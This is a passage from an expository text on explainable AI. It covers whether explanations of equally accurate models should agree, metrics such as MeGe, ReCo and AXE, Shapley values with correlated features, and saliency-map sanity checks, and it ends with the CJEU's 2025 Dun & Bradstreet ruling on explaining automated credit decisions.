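The score is 1 if a single threshold lies above the distance for every pair of correct models and below the distance for every pair that disagrees.

In a hypothetical example, S⁼ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and S≠ contains 0.4 and 0.7. The distances in S⁼ average 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77. The best threshold for ReCo is 0.6. Four of the five distances up to 0.6 come from S⁼, and the only larger distance comes from S≠, so ReCo is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8.

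This example also shows a weakness in the formula. Fel and colleagues call A and B the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but the denominators of those rates are normally the sizes of S⁼ and S≠. With the usual definitions, the best threshold would be 0.3 and the score 0.75. In the printed formula, one large distance can determine the result, as 0.7 does here. The score also depends on how often the models err, although Fel and colleagues wanted a measure independent of accuracy.

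### Different predictions require different explanations

ReCo covers a case that Molnar's definition of consistency leaves out, in which two models contradict each other. Fel and colleagues borrow the law of non-contradiction from logic. If two models make different predictions for an image, they argue, the same explanation cannot account for both, so the explanations should differ:

fᵢ(x) ≠ fⱼ(x) ⇒ φ(fᵢ, x) ≠ φ(fⱼ, x).

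This requirement identifies explainers whose explanations agree for the wrong reason. Suppose an explainer traced the outlines in the image without using the model. Every distance would be 0 and MeGe would be a perfect 1, but no threshold could separate the pairs that agree from the pairs that don't, so its ReCo would be 0.

Whether identical explanations of contrary predictions are a contradiction depends on how much information an explanation contains. Two models could both rely on the dark patches around an animal's eyes, but one could classify it as a panda and the other as a raccoon. Their heatmaps could be identical and both faithful, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the model uses it. Fel later made this limitation a main theme of the thesis. By contrast, if two models have the same average prediction but assign different probabilities to an input, their SHAP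 values for that input have different sums and so cannot all be equal.

### Results on image classifiers

Fel and colleagues used four datasets: 50 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs; CIFAR-10, with 60,000 small colour images; EuroSAT, with 27,000 satellite images; and Fashion-MNIST, with 70,000 greyscale images of clothing. On each dataset, they trained five networks of a standard type called ResNet, which reached similar accuracies. They compared seven explainers. Saliency, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are slope-based. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use the last layer that still has a spatial layout. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

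First they checked whether the scores react to damage. They added random noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of a network's layers, or trained networks on data with the same shares of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, but a standard measure of faithfulness hardly moved. That measure tests whether blanking out random sets of pixels lowers the output most when the explainer had given those pixels high scores. This result is expected, since an explainer can describe a bad model correctly. It also means that MeGe and ReCo assess the models and the explainer together, so a low score alone does not show whether the networks learned different things or the explainer described them badly.

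On ImageNet, RISE and Grad-CAM were about equally faithful, at 0.67 and 0.69. Fel and colleagues preferred RISE because it had higher MeGe (0.66 against 0.34) and ReCo (0.59 against 0.35). Those scores are a weak reason to choose RISE for understanding one particular network, because the five networks may really differ.

On CIFAR-10 they added a second family of networks, which they constrained to be 1-Lipschitz. The output of such a network can never change by more than the input does:

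|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ |x − z| for all inputs x and z.

Both families had an accuracy of about 78%, give or take four percentage points.

| Explainer | Faithfulness, ResNet | MeGe, ResNet | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ResNet | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
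| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For the ordinary networks, more faithful explainers tend to have higher ReCo. The three most faithful score 0.49 or more, and the other four score 0.15 or less. This fits the second premise, since an explainer has to describe the models correctly before it can show what they share. MeGe doesn't follow this pattern, as Integrated Gradients scores about the same as RISE despite being far less faithful. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the way Integrated Gradients, like Gradient × Input, multiplies its scores by the pixel values. Both networks receive the same image, so some of the agreement comes from the image rather than from what the networks learned.

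The 1-Lipschitz networks score higher than the ResNets with every explainer except Grad-CAM++, and the ReCo of SmoothGrad rises from 0.15 to 0.90. The similarity between two explanations therefore depends on the type of model, the explainer and the data. The Lipschitz constraint may not account for the whole difference, because the 1-Lipschitz networks also had a different and much smaller architecture.

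The MeGe values are safer to compare with one another than to interpret on their own. If the distance is 1 − |ρ|, it can never exceed 1, and MeGe can never be below 0.5. Several published values are below 0.5, so the experiments apparently used a different scale.

### Convergence as evidence of a real pattern

Hancox-Li (2020) draws on the philosophy of science in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* to explain why similar explanations are desirable. Scientists have more confidence in a result when they can derive it in several ways that are at least partly independent, an idea that philosophers often trace to the biologist Richard Levins. If models built on different assumptions lead to the same result, the result does not depend on the assumptions that differ. Hancox-Li extends this reasoning to explanations. The same explanation across several good models is evidence of a real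 pattern in the world, but if the explanations differ, any one of them may only reflect the developer's choice of model.

Part of the argument is that three mediocre methods that agree can be more trustworthy than one good method, if they are independent. Every step in a single chain of reasoning has to be right, so a method with five steps, each with a 5% chance of error, goes wrong about 23% of the time. When several independent methods agree, the shared result is wrong only if all of them fail. If three methods are each wrong 20% of the time, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

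The multiplication is valid only if the methods fail independently. Suppose the data have a 10% chance of containing an error that misleads every method in the same way, and each method is otherwise wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all three are wrong is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 10.7%. Adding three more methods on the same data would reduce it only to 10.006%, and adding more could never bring it below 10%. Applying the three additional methods instead to a second dataset, collected independently and with its own 10% chance of error, would reduce it to about 1.1%.

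Hancox-Li leaves open whether equally good models count as partly independent. They share their data and labels, usually the explainer, and often the architecture. Their agreement can rule out errors that come from a random seed or from one model's form, but not errors in anything they share. Agreement between a linear model and a neural network is thus better evidence than agreement between two copies of one network trained with different seeds, and agreement across separately collected datasets is better still.

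Disagreement between explanations is informative too. Hancox-Li cites an analysis by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin, which found that among good models for the COMPAS data, those that relied less on criminal history relied more on race, and vice versa. An analyst who saw only one model in which race hardly mattered could not conclude that race was unimportant in the data.

The argument applies only where the user cares about real patterns. Hancox-Li accepts that an organization may not need them if it only has to explain how its model processed an application. A scientist looking for hypotheses needs them, and so does a developer deciding which data to collect for the next version. The case of a rejected applicant is harder because, even if an explanation of the bank's model is accurate, the applicant is likely to take it as a justification, which should rest on more than the choice of one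 model from a hundred equally good ones. Hancox-Li considers it a form of miseducation to give a lay person that single explanation without mentioning the others.

Having several good models also creates a moral hazard, because an organization could search them for one in which race and gender appear unimportant and publish only that model's explanation. Rudin regards the choice between good models as an advantage, because experts can impose sensible constraints without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li replies that when many features are causally entangled, expert knowledge will seldom narrow the candidates to one, so the organization will make the final choice.

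None of this justifies designing explainers so that their outputs match, because agreement is evidence only if the explanations could have disagreed. An explainer built to give every model the same explanation would give the user no new evidence about the world.

### Tests with additional models

Some evaluation methods use the idea directly. The online catalogue of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes tests in which researchers train additional models on the same data and use them to check an explanation of the original model. It lists four sources for tests of this kind:

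- Fan and colleagues (2020) compute the similarity between the explanations of different models for the same input.
- Nguyen and colleagues (2020) take the features that an explanation of the first model highlights, alter them, and measure whether the prediction of a second model changes.
- Hvilshøj and colleagues (2021) test counterfactual explanations, which give a change to the input that would alter the prediction. They accept a counterfactual as plausible only if it also changes the prediction of a second model.
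- Jiang and colleagues (2023) make many small changes to the weights of the original model and count how many counterfactuals still work for all the resulting models.

Only the test by Fan and colleagues measures consistency as defined here. The others measure whether an explanation of one model also holds for another, which can be useful in itself. A network may change its prediction because of a few altered pixels that no person would notice. A counterfactual that exploits this weakness is faithful to that network but will often fail on a second one, whereas a change that turns a picture of a 4 into a 9 should work on both. The test by Jiang and colleagues matters to a loan applicant who follows the advice to save another €2,000 and reapplies after the bank has updated its model. However, it covers only models close to the original, and the advice may be useless for the much more distant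 models that the Rashomon set also contains.

A failed test doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong. If the first lender's model uses income and the second lender's uses savings, a correct explanation of the first will fail the test by Nguyen and colleagues. In their DFKI catalogue, Dembinsky and colleagues warn that different architectures may learn different but valid reasons, so neither high nor low agreement always reflects the quality of an explanation. They give the same reason for leaving similarity across models out of their criterion of consistency, and they cite the Rashomon effect. Only 4 of the 362 publications in their review propose a test of similarity across models, while 119 propose comparing explanations with a known or human-annotated correct answer.

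One way to respect this warning is to report agreement and faithfulness separately. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) does this for language models that name the three features behind a decision. The average overlap between two models' named features was 0.729 for monitoring prompts and 0.676 for recommending an adviser. Overlap was higher between closely related models, for example between 0.81 and 0.85 for pairs of Claude models on the monitoring task. The paper uses separate measures to test whether the named features match how the models decide. Without them, high overlap could mean only that related models have learned to give similar-sounding reasons.

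### When the common component is a common mistake

Models trained on one dataset can also share a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. One example is the ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. Faithful explanations of models that rely on these marks will agree.

Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) produced such a case on purpose in *AGRI-Fidelity*. They took recordings of healthy and sick poultry and added high-frequency noise to all the recordings of sick birds. Four networks with different architectures then learned to tell the two groups apart with accuracies between 94% and 99%. The researchers computed an attribution for each network and kept the moments and frequencies with the highest scores. When they removed the regions that the networks had in common from recordings of sick birds, the networks became much less confident.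 In the recordings where the noise seemed to dominate, the average drop ranged from 0.45 to 0.85, depending on the network. The networks did depend on these regions, so agreement and faithfulness together did not reveal the problem.

Their remedy is a test that relies on coughs being short and the added noise being constant. The researchers shift each network's highlighted regions along the recording by a different random amount and measure how much agreement remains. The shifts remove nearly all agreement on a cough but do not affect agreement on constant noise. With four networks and a sound that fills 5% of the recording, only about 0.05³ of the agreement, or roughly one part in 8,000, would remain by chance. The test flagged 81 of the 121 recordings of sick birds, which all contained the noise, and 19 of the 139 recordings of healthy birds, which did not contain it.

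The test thus missed a third of the contaminated recordings. It also works only for shortcuts that are constant in time. If the recording equipment clicked only in the sick birds' barn, the click would pass as a real signal, and the test would wrongly flag a real symptom that made a continuous sound. The researchers could design the test because they knew how a disease sound should differ from background noise. In many other fields, nobody knows in advance how a real signal should differ from a shortcut.

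Sharing an explanation can spread errors as well. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) reports that when several language models were given the same written chain of reasoning for problems in MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, they gave the same answer 66% of the time, compared with 25% without the shared reasoning. In some of the additional matches, the models all gave the same wrong answer.

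The objection affects the two purposes of explanation differently. The poultry networks had all learned the same regularity, so faithful explanations of them should all show the noise. A developer looking for the flaw needs them to show it. But someone using the explanations to learn about the birds would be wrong to conclude that sick birds make a high-pitched hum. Training more networks on the same recordings could not correct that mistake, but recordings from another farm, without the added noise, could.

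## Why agreement is wrong when models reach the same decision differently

Unlike the poultry networks, many equally good models have learned different things. In *Properties of Explanations*, Molnar therefore attaches a reservation to consistency. If two models make similar predictions from different features, high consistency is undesirable, and it is desirable only "if the models really rely on similar relationships". As an argument, the reservation runs as follows:

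1. A faithful explanation of a model gives credit to the features that this model uses.
2. Two models can make the same predictions from different features.
3. Faithful explanations of two such models therefore differ, and an explainer that returns the same explanation for both must misdescribe at least one of them.

Breiman's regressions and the Rashomon quartet show that models can perform about equally well while using features differently. A faithful feature attribution reflects how a model uses its features, almost by definition, although people disagree about what "uses" means when features are correlated.

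The explainer's error depends on how different the models are. Let D be the distance between the two correct explanations and d the distance between the two the explainer returns. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the explainer's errors on the two models add up to at least D − d. If the explainer returns the same explanation for both models (d = 0), that explanation can't be correct for both. It can be correct for one and off by D for the other, or off by D/2 for both.

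Disagreement isn't good in itself. The errors also add up to at least d − D, so explanations that are further apart than the models warrant are wrong too. An explainer that returned random numbers would produce different explanations even for two identical models.

### Two identical columns

In the simplest case, two features are equal in every row of the data. Suppose a lender gets each applicant's income from two registries, and the two figures, x1 and x2, always match. Both are on a scale where the average income is 0. Model f returns x1 as its score and model g returns x2, so each model uses only one of the figures. Their scores are the same for every applicant, so no accuracy test on these data can distinguish them.

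A Shapley value depends on v(S), the prediction to expect when only the features in the set S are known. With two features there are two orders in which to reveal them, and averaging over both gives

φ1 = ½·[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(1,2) − v(2)]

φ2 = ½·[v(2) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(1,2) − v(1)].

For f, v(∅) is the average score, 0, because neither input is known. Once x1 is known, the score is x1, so v(1) and v(1,2) both equal x1. Only v(2), the expected score when x2 alone is known, depends on how the analyst fills in x1.

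The analyst can ignore the correlation and draw x1 from the whole population even though x2 is known. Then v(2) = 0, which gives φ1 = ½·x1 + ½·x1 = x1 and φ2 = 0. Or the analyst can account for the correlation and set x1 equal to the known x2. Then v(2) = x1, which gives φ1 = ½·x1 + ½·(x1 − x1) = x1/2 and φ2 = x1/2. The calculation for g is the same with the features swapped.

| How the analyst fills in the unknown feature | Attribution for f = x1 | Attribution for g = x2 |
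|---|---|---|
| Breaking the correlation | (x1, 0) | (0, x2) |
| Respecting the correlation | (x1/2, x1/2) | (x2/2, x2/2) |

Since x1 and x2 are equal, the two attributions in the bottom row are identical. An analyst who keeps the correlation finds perfect consistency, while one who breaks it finds that the models have nothing in common. Only the top row describes the models correctly, because changing x2 does not change the output of f. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find the same contrast for f with binary features.

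The columns need not be exact copies. Suppose x1 and x2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and both equal 1 for some applicant. Attributions that respect the correlation are (0.525, 0.475) for f and (0.475, 0.525) for g, which few readers would tell apart. The linear models at the two ends of the Rashomon set, with weights (1.21, −0.21) and (−0.21, 1.21), get about (0.54, 0.46) and (0.46, 0.54). These explanations also look nearly the same, but both give a positive attribution to the feature whose negative weight lowered the prediction.

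### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend breaking the correlation on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers someone enters into the program. The real attributes influence each other, but only the entered numbers cause the program's output. To find out what one number does, an analyst should therefore change it without changing the others, which breaks the correlation.

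The objection is that this requires predictions for impossible inputs. Chen and colleagues attribute this objection to a 2019 paper by Frye and others. To compute v(2) for f, the analyst combines one applicant's figure from the second registry with another applicant's figure from the first, producing a pair that appears in no real row. Such inputs do no harm in the registry example, because f is a simple formula and its output for a mismatched pair is clear. But a neural network's outputs far from its training data can be close to arbitrary, and then the attributions partly describe behaviour that never affects anyone.

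Chen and colleagues argue that neither breaking nor keeping the correlations between features is correct in general, because breaking them is true to the model and keeping them is true to the data. In the first of two tests, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the population average, starting from the top. The ranking that breaks correlations lowered the predicted log odds of default far more. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model with weight βᵢ and feature mean μᵢ, the Shapley value with broken correlations is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its mean. The real support for breaking correlations here is that an applicant cannot change the bank's decision through a feature the bank's model ignores.

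One experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, plus noise. The model fitted to this data was a lasso, a regression that drops most features and tends to keep only one from a correlated group. Shapley values that respected correlations placed more of the 40 true genes at the top of the ranking than Shapley values that ignored them, because they gave credit to genes that influenced the response but that the lasso had dropped.

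Chen and colleagues found a possible way around the dilemma. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that itself divides weight among correlated features, and explained it with the calculation that breaks correlations. This also recovered more true genes than the same calculation did for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the calculation that accounts for correlations took six hours. A scientist who wants to spread credit over correlated genes can therefore choose a model that does so, and still use an explainer that describes the model correctly.

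*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third option, which uses knowledge of how the features influence each other. For a linear model with two features, it gives the same attributions as breaking the correlation if a common cause produces the correlation, and the same attributions as respecting it if the features influence each other in a cycle. An applicant's actual income is a common cause of both registry entries, so f and g would again get different attributions. This option requires knowing the causal structure, which can seldom be inferred from the data alone.

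You can't tell from an explainer's name which calculation an analyst ran. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in a way that preserves correlations between features, but that is hard to compute, so their software approximated it by treating features as independent. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is right and the definition is wrong, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the question as controversial. A study that reports highly consistent SHAP values on collinear features means little unless it specifies the calculation.

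### How alike are two models that predict alike?

Two models can be alike in their labels, their outputs, their whole function or their mechanism, and each kind of similarity has different consequences for their explanations. Distinguishing these kinds requires the idea of the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie. In the registry example, applicants are on the manifold when their two incomes match and off it when they differ.

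| What is the same | Example | What faithful explanations must share |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on a test set | Risks of 51% and 99%, both labelled "high" | Very little |
| Outputs on the data manifold | f = x1 and g = x2, with identical columns | The total to explain, but not its division among features |
| The function, for every possible input | x1² − x2² and (x1 − x2)·(x1 + x2) | The feature attributions, but not the account of internal steps |
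| The mechanism | Two copies of a network with the hidden units in a different order | Everything except the names of the parts |

Requiring identical attributions is reasonable when two models compute the same function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if the networks are built very differently. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, they require attributions to be identical for such networks, a condition they call implementation invariance.

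Their reason is that an attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs, a task that doesn't involve the steps in between. They add that a large network may have several settings of its weights that compute the same function, and the random start of training may decide which one the developer gets. Attributions that depended on that accident would be undesirable.

Explainers based on the slope of the output, such as Integrated Gradients, give the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function, because the slope is a property of the function. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not. Both pass credit back from the output through the layers, and their rules can credit features differently when the same calculation is arranged differently. If LRP heatmaps of two networks differ, the networks may rely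 on different pixels, or they may compute the same function in different ways. The second kind of difference can mislead an analyst who wants to know which features matter, but it may be exactly what an analyst studying the mechanism needs to see. For example, one network may compute x1² − x2² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, while another multiplies their sum by their difference. An account of the networks' internal steps should record this.

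Implementation invariance doesn't determine which of the two ways of computing Shapley values to use. The models f and g give different outputs when x1 and x2 differ, so they are not functionally equivalent, and the condition doesn't require their attributions to match or to differ. It also doesn't determine a single correct attribution for a given function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with a starting point of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the straight line to the input. Shapley values attribute half to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between their answers somewhat subjective.

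Architecture is a poor guide to whether two models reason differently. Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) for every number z, a network with two such units can compute the same weighted sum as a linear regression, and it would then be wrong to give the two models different attributions. The poultry networks had four different architectures, but all relied on the added noise. Conversely, f and g have the same architecture, a weighted sum of two features, but use no feature in common. Different architectures may still make different reasoning more likely, but we can only establish that two models reason differently by examining them.

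### Model relativism

Most methods for grading explanations give no credit for describing differences in how models reach the same decision, and some penalize it. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes three principles for judging explanations. Local contextualization means that the best explanation may change with the input, and model relativism means that it may change with the model. On-manifold evaluation means that the quality of an explanation for a real input should not depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs.

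Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, strengthen model relativism, turning Molnar's reservation into a requirement for evaluation methods. The 2025 version only rules out scores that are always higher when the explanation stays the same after the model changes. In the 2026 version, if two models from a Rashomon set make similar predictions through different mechanisms, explanations that differ accordingly should score higher.

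A common way to evaluate explanations of image classifiers rewards the same explanation for every model, even when the models reach the same decision differently. Researchers mark the "correct" region of a photograph, usually the object, and grade each explanation by how well it matches that region. A faithful explanation of a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow would get a low grade, while an explainer that always highlighted the animal would get a high one.

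Rawal and colleagues also find the problem in linear models, where researchers often treat the weights as the correct explanation. They compare a model with weights (0.7, 0.3) to one with weights (0.5, 0.3) and suppose that the two make similar predictions. This is plausible because, if both models classify by whether the weighted sum is positive and the features are normal with mean 0 and equal variance, they disagree on 4.3% of inputs when the features are uncorrelated and on about 0.8% when the correlation is 0.95. Yet the first model gives x1 2.3 times the weight of x2, while the second gives it 1.7 times.

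The usual measures of agreement, such as top-k overlap, sign agreement and rank correlation, depend only on order and sign. Any explanation with two positive numbers and the larger one first gets the same score for both models. An explainer could return (0.9, 0.1) every time and score as well as one that returned the true weights. In the 2025 paper, Rawal and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which weights of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) also get identical scores.

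The problem here is more the ranking than the comparison with a correct answer. A linear model's weights change when the model changes, and a measure that compared their actual values would detect the change. The marked photographs have a more serious flaw, because their correct answer doesn't depend on the model.

### How AXE grades an explanation

As an alternative, Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, short for ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation. It rests on the idea that the features an explanation ranks highest should allow someone to predict what the model did. The analyst chooses a number of features n and a number of neighbours k, and then proceeds as follows:

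1. For each input, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Delete all other columns from the dataset.
3. Find the k rows that are closest to the input on the remaining columns.
4. Look up the model's own predictions for those rows, and take the majority as a guess at its prediction for the input.
5. Repeat this for every input and report the share of correct guesses.

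Step 4 uses the model's predictions rather than the true labels, so the grade depends on the model. Steps 2 and 3 use only existing rows, so the model never processes an artificial input. To avoid choosing n, the analyst can run the procedure for every possible n and combine the scores. As printed, the algorithm does not exclude the input from its own neighbours. With k = 1, the algorithm would nearly always guess correctly, so an implementation has to leave the input out.

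Rawal and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four clusters of points around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that predicts 1 whenever x1 is positive. If an explanation of the prediction at (2, 2) ranks x1 first, the nearest rows have x1 close to 2, the model predicts 1 for all of them, and the score is about 1. If it ranks x2 first, the nearest rows have x2 close to 2 and come equally from the clusters around (2, 2) and (−2, 2), so the score is about 0.5.

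They compare this with the prediction gap, a common measure of how much the model's output changes when the top-ranked features are changed slightly. At (2, 2), small changes to x1 never reach the boundary at 0, so the output stays the same and the measure can't distinguish between the two explanations. Changes large enough to cross the boundary are more likely to produce points where there are no data.

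Developers can manipulate a discriminatory model so that standard explainers attribute its decisions to harmless features. In their main experiment, Rawal and colleagues graded explanations of ten such models, all of which decided by race or gender, from three datasets on credit and crime. AXE scored explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 when they named the protected attribute and between 0.680 and 0.765 when they named a decoy feature, so it scored the correct explanation higher every time. The prediction gap on important features failed to do so for three of the ten models, and the prediction gap on unimportant features failed for seven.

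They also ran AXE on four datasets with two model types and seven explainers, one of which returned random attributions. Both versions of the prediction gap ranked the random explainer surprisingly high. AXE gave broadly similar results with k set to 1, 3, 5 and 9.

These results come from favourable conditions. Each manipulated model used a single feature, and each candidate explanation, which the researchers wrote by hand, named a single feature. If one feature determines every prediction, nearest neighbours on that feature will recover nearly all the predictions. A model that combines twenty features would be a harder test. The experiments also cover only tabular data and models with two possible outputs.

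AXE also retains part of the weakness that Rawal and colleagues criticize. Its score depends only on which features come first, so (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) score the same as explanations of the model with weights (0.5, 0.3). Reversing every sign in an explanation wouldn't change its score either. A score of 0.5 marks a useless explanation only if the two predictions are equally common. If a model labels 80% of the rows positive, an irrelevant feature scores from 0.68 with one neighbour to 0.80 with many.

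A more basic limit is that a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. In the registry example, deleting either x1 or x2 leaves the same column of numbers, and f and g make the same predictions, so AXE gives the explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) equal scores for both models. In the four-cluster illustration, ranking x2 first scored badly only because x1 and x2 were unrelated. Without the clusters at (−2, 2) and (2, −2), x2 would predict the model's output almost perfectly, and the wrong explanation would score nearly as well as the right one.

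### When models differ only where there are no data

Two of the principles also conflict in the registry example. The models f and g use different features, so model relativism requires different explanations. But they behave identically for all real applicants and differ only for mismatched incomes, so on-manifold evaluation requires similar explanations.

Rawal and colleagues address models that differ only off the manifold, on inputs that never occur, but they assume that such models decide every real case by the same rule. The models' explanations should then match for real inputs, because the same features produce the same outputs, and differ for the other inputs, where the models use different features. Under this assumption, the two principles don't conflict.

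The assumption does not follow from identical outputs. For example, f and g process every real applicant differently, but the difference happens not to affect the score. An analyst can find it only by testing the models on mismatched incomes, which on-manifold evaluation excludes, or by reading their formulas, which goes beyond testing outputs. A method that uses only a model's outputs on real data cannot distinguish f from g, so it cannot fully satisfy model relativism.

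Which column the lender uses matters only if the two can differ, and they can because real records contain errors. Suppose the first registry drops a digit from one applicant's income. Model f will give that applicant a low score and g will not, and the applicant needs to know which record to have corrected. The mistaken entry is off the manifold of the training data, but it belongs to a real person. People who ask for an explanation often have unusual cases, so a rule that disregards unusual inputs will leave out some of the cases where an explanation is most useful.

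It is a mistake to give every unrealistic input equal weight, because a network's response to pixels that no camera could produce is little evidence of how it treats photographs. An analyst can test changes that could really happen, such as a missing digit or a registry that stops reporting, and state which ones they tested. This keeps the explanation tied to real use while still treating f and g as different models.

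### Explainers that ignore the model

Explanations of different models can also match because the explainer hardly uses the models. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which examined explainers that produce heatmaps of images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. After each step they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. If the heatmap stays the same even after all the weights have been replaced, it can't have described what the network learned.

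A second check used networks trained on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their heatmaps should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks because their explanations changed. Guided Backpropagation, which follows gradients back through the network but discards negative values, failed because its explanations stayed almost the same when the weights were randomized. With Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized many blocks of the network. The sizes of the scores also stayed correlated with the originals, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. The outline and the sizes persisted because both methods multiply by the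 pixel values.

Adebayo and colleagues compared these heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The two looked strikingly alike, so some explainers that people use are close to the outline-tracing explainer that would earn a perfect MeGe and a ReCo of 0.

Later work has kept the principle but questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. The experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and compared a network trained to recognize the digit with one trained to recognize the shape. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the check. The design suits the question of agreement because the two networks receive the same input but should use different parts of it, and the researcher knows which parts.

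In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe two flaws in these checks. One is that noise scores well. They prove that SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, is close to its minimum when two heatmaps are statistically unrelated, so an explainer that returned random dots would pass with one of the best scores. This favours gradient methods, whose heatmaps are already noisy. The researchers also blurred parts of the images in order of their heatmap scores and recorded how the predictions changed. In this test, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP were clearly more faithful than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization check.

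The other flaw is that randomizing the top layers leaves part of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are random or trained. A faithful explainer must therefore give that pixel a low score before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above the twelfth layer of a standard network, the surface of a lake remained irrelevant and the outline of a fish remained relevant. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer, so randomizing that layer barely changes the output. Likewise, two equally good classifiers built on the same lower layers should have partly similar explanations, and complete disagreement between them would be suspicious.

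In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in two ways. The first averages each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. The second randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes, instead of comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. Removing the noise narrowed the largest gap in similarity between explainers from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. With the disorder measure, none of the ten explainers was best on every task.

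Researchers still run the check, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomizes all layers and drops SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the check as one diagnostic among several and reports that its own method, SplitLRP, is largely insensitive to it. After the last three layers of a network were randomized, the rank correlation with the original heatmap was about 1.00. Some similarity is expected because the lower layers were intact, but a correlation that high means the ranking of pixels would be much the same whatever the last three layers had learned, even though those layers turn the network's features into a class.

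*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to methods that search a network's internal activity for concepts. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of emotional processing in a dead fish. Similarly, a simple classifier given the activity of a language model with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The paper recommends comparing findings from a trained network with findings from random versions of it, but calls this a low bar. Sarpong and Commey likewise regard the checks by Adebayo and colleagues as necessary but not sufficient. If an explainer passes, its output depends on the model in some way but may still describe the model badly. If it fails, agreement between its explanations of equally good models can't count as evidence that the models work alike.

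### When the deployed model has to be explained

Some situations require an explanation of the specific model in use. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on one such situation on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, ECLI:EU:C:2025:117). The case concerns Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions about them.

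A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the regulation by failing to provide that information. The dispute was then about what the company had to disclose.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, and it must enable them to understand and challenge the decision. The company does not have to publish its algorithm, but according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the CDBF's summary of the judgment, it must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice to establish that customer's credit profile. If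 the company invokes business secrecy, it may have to give the information to an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

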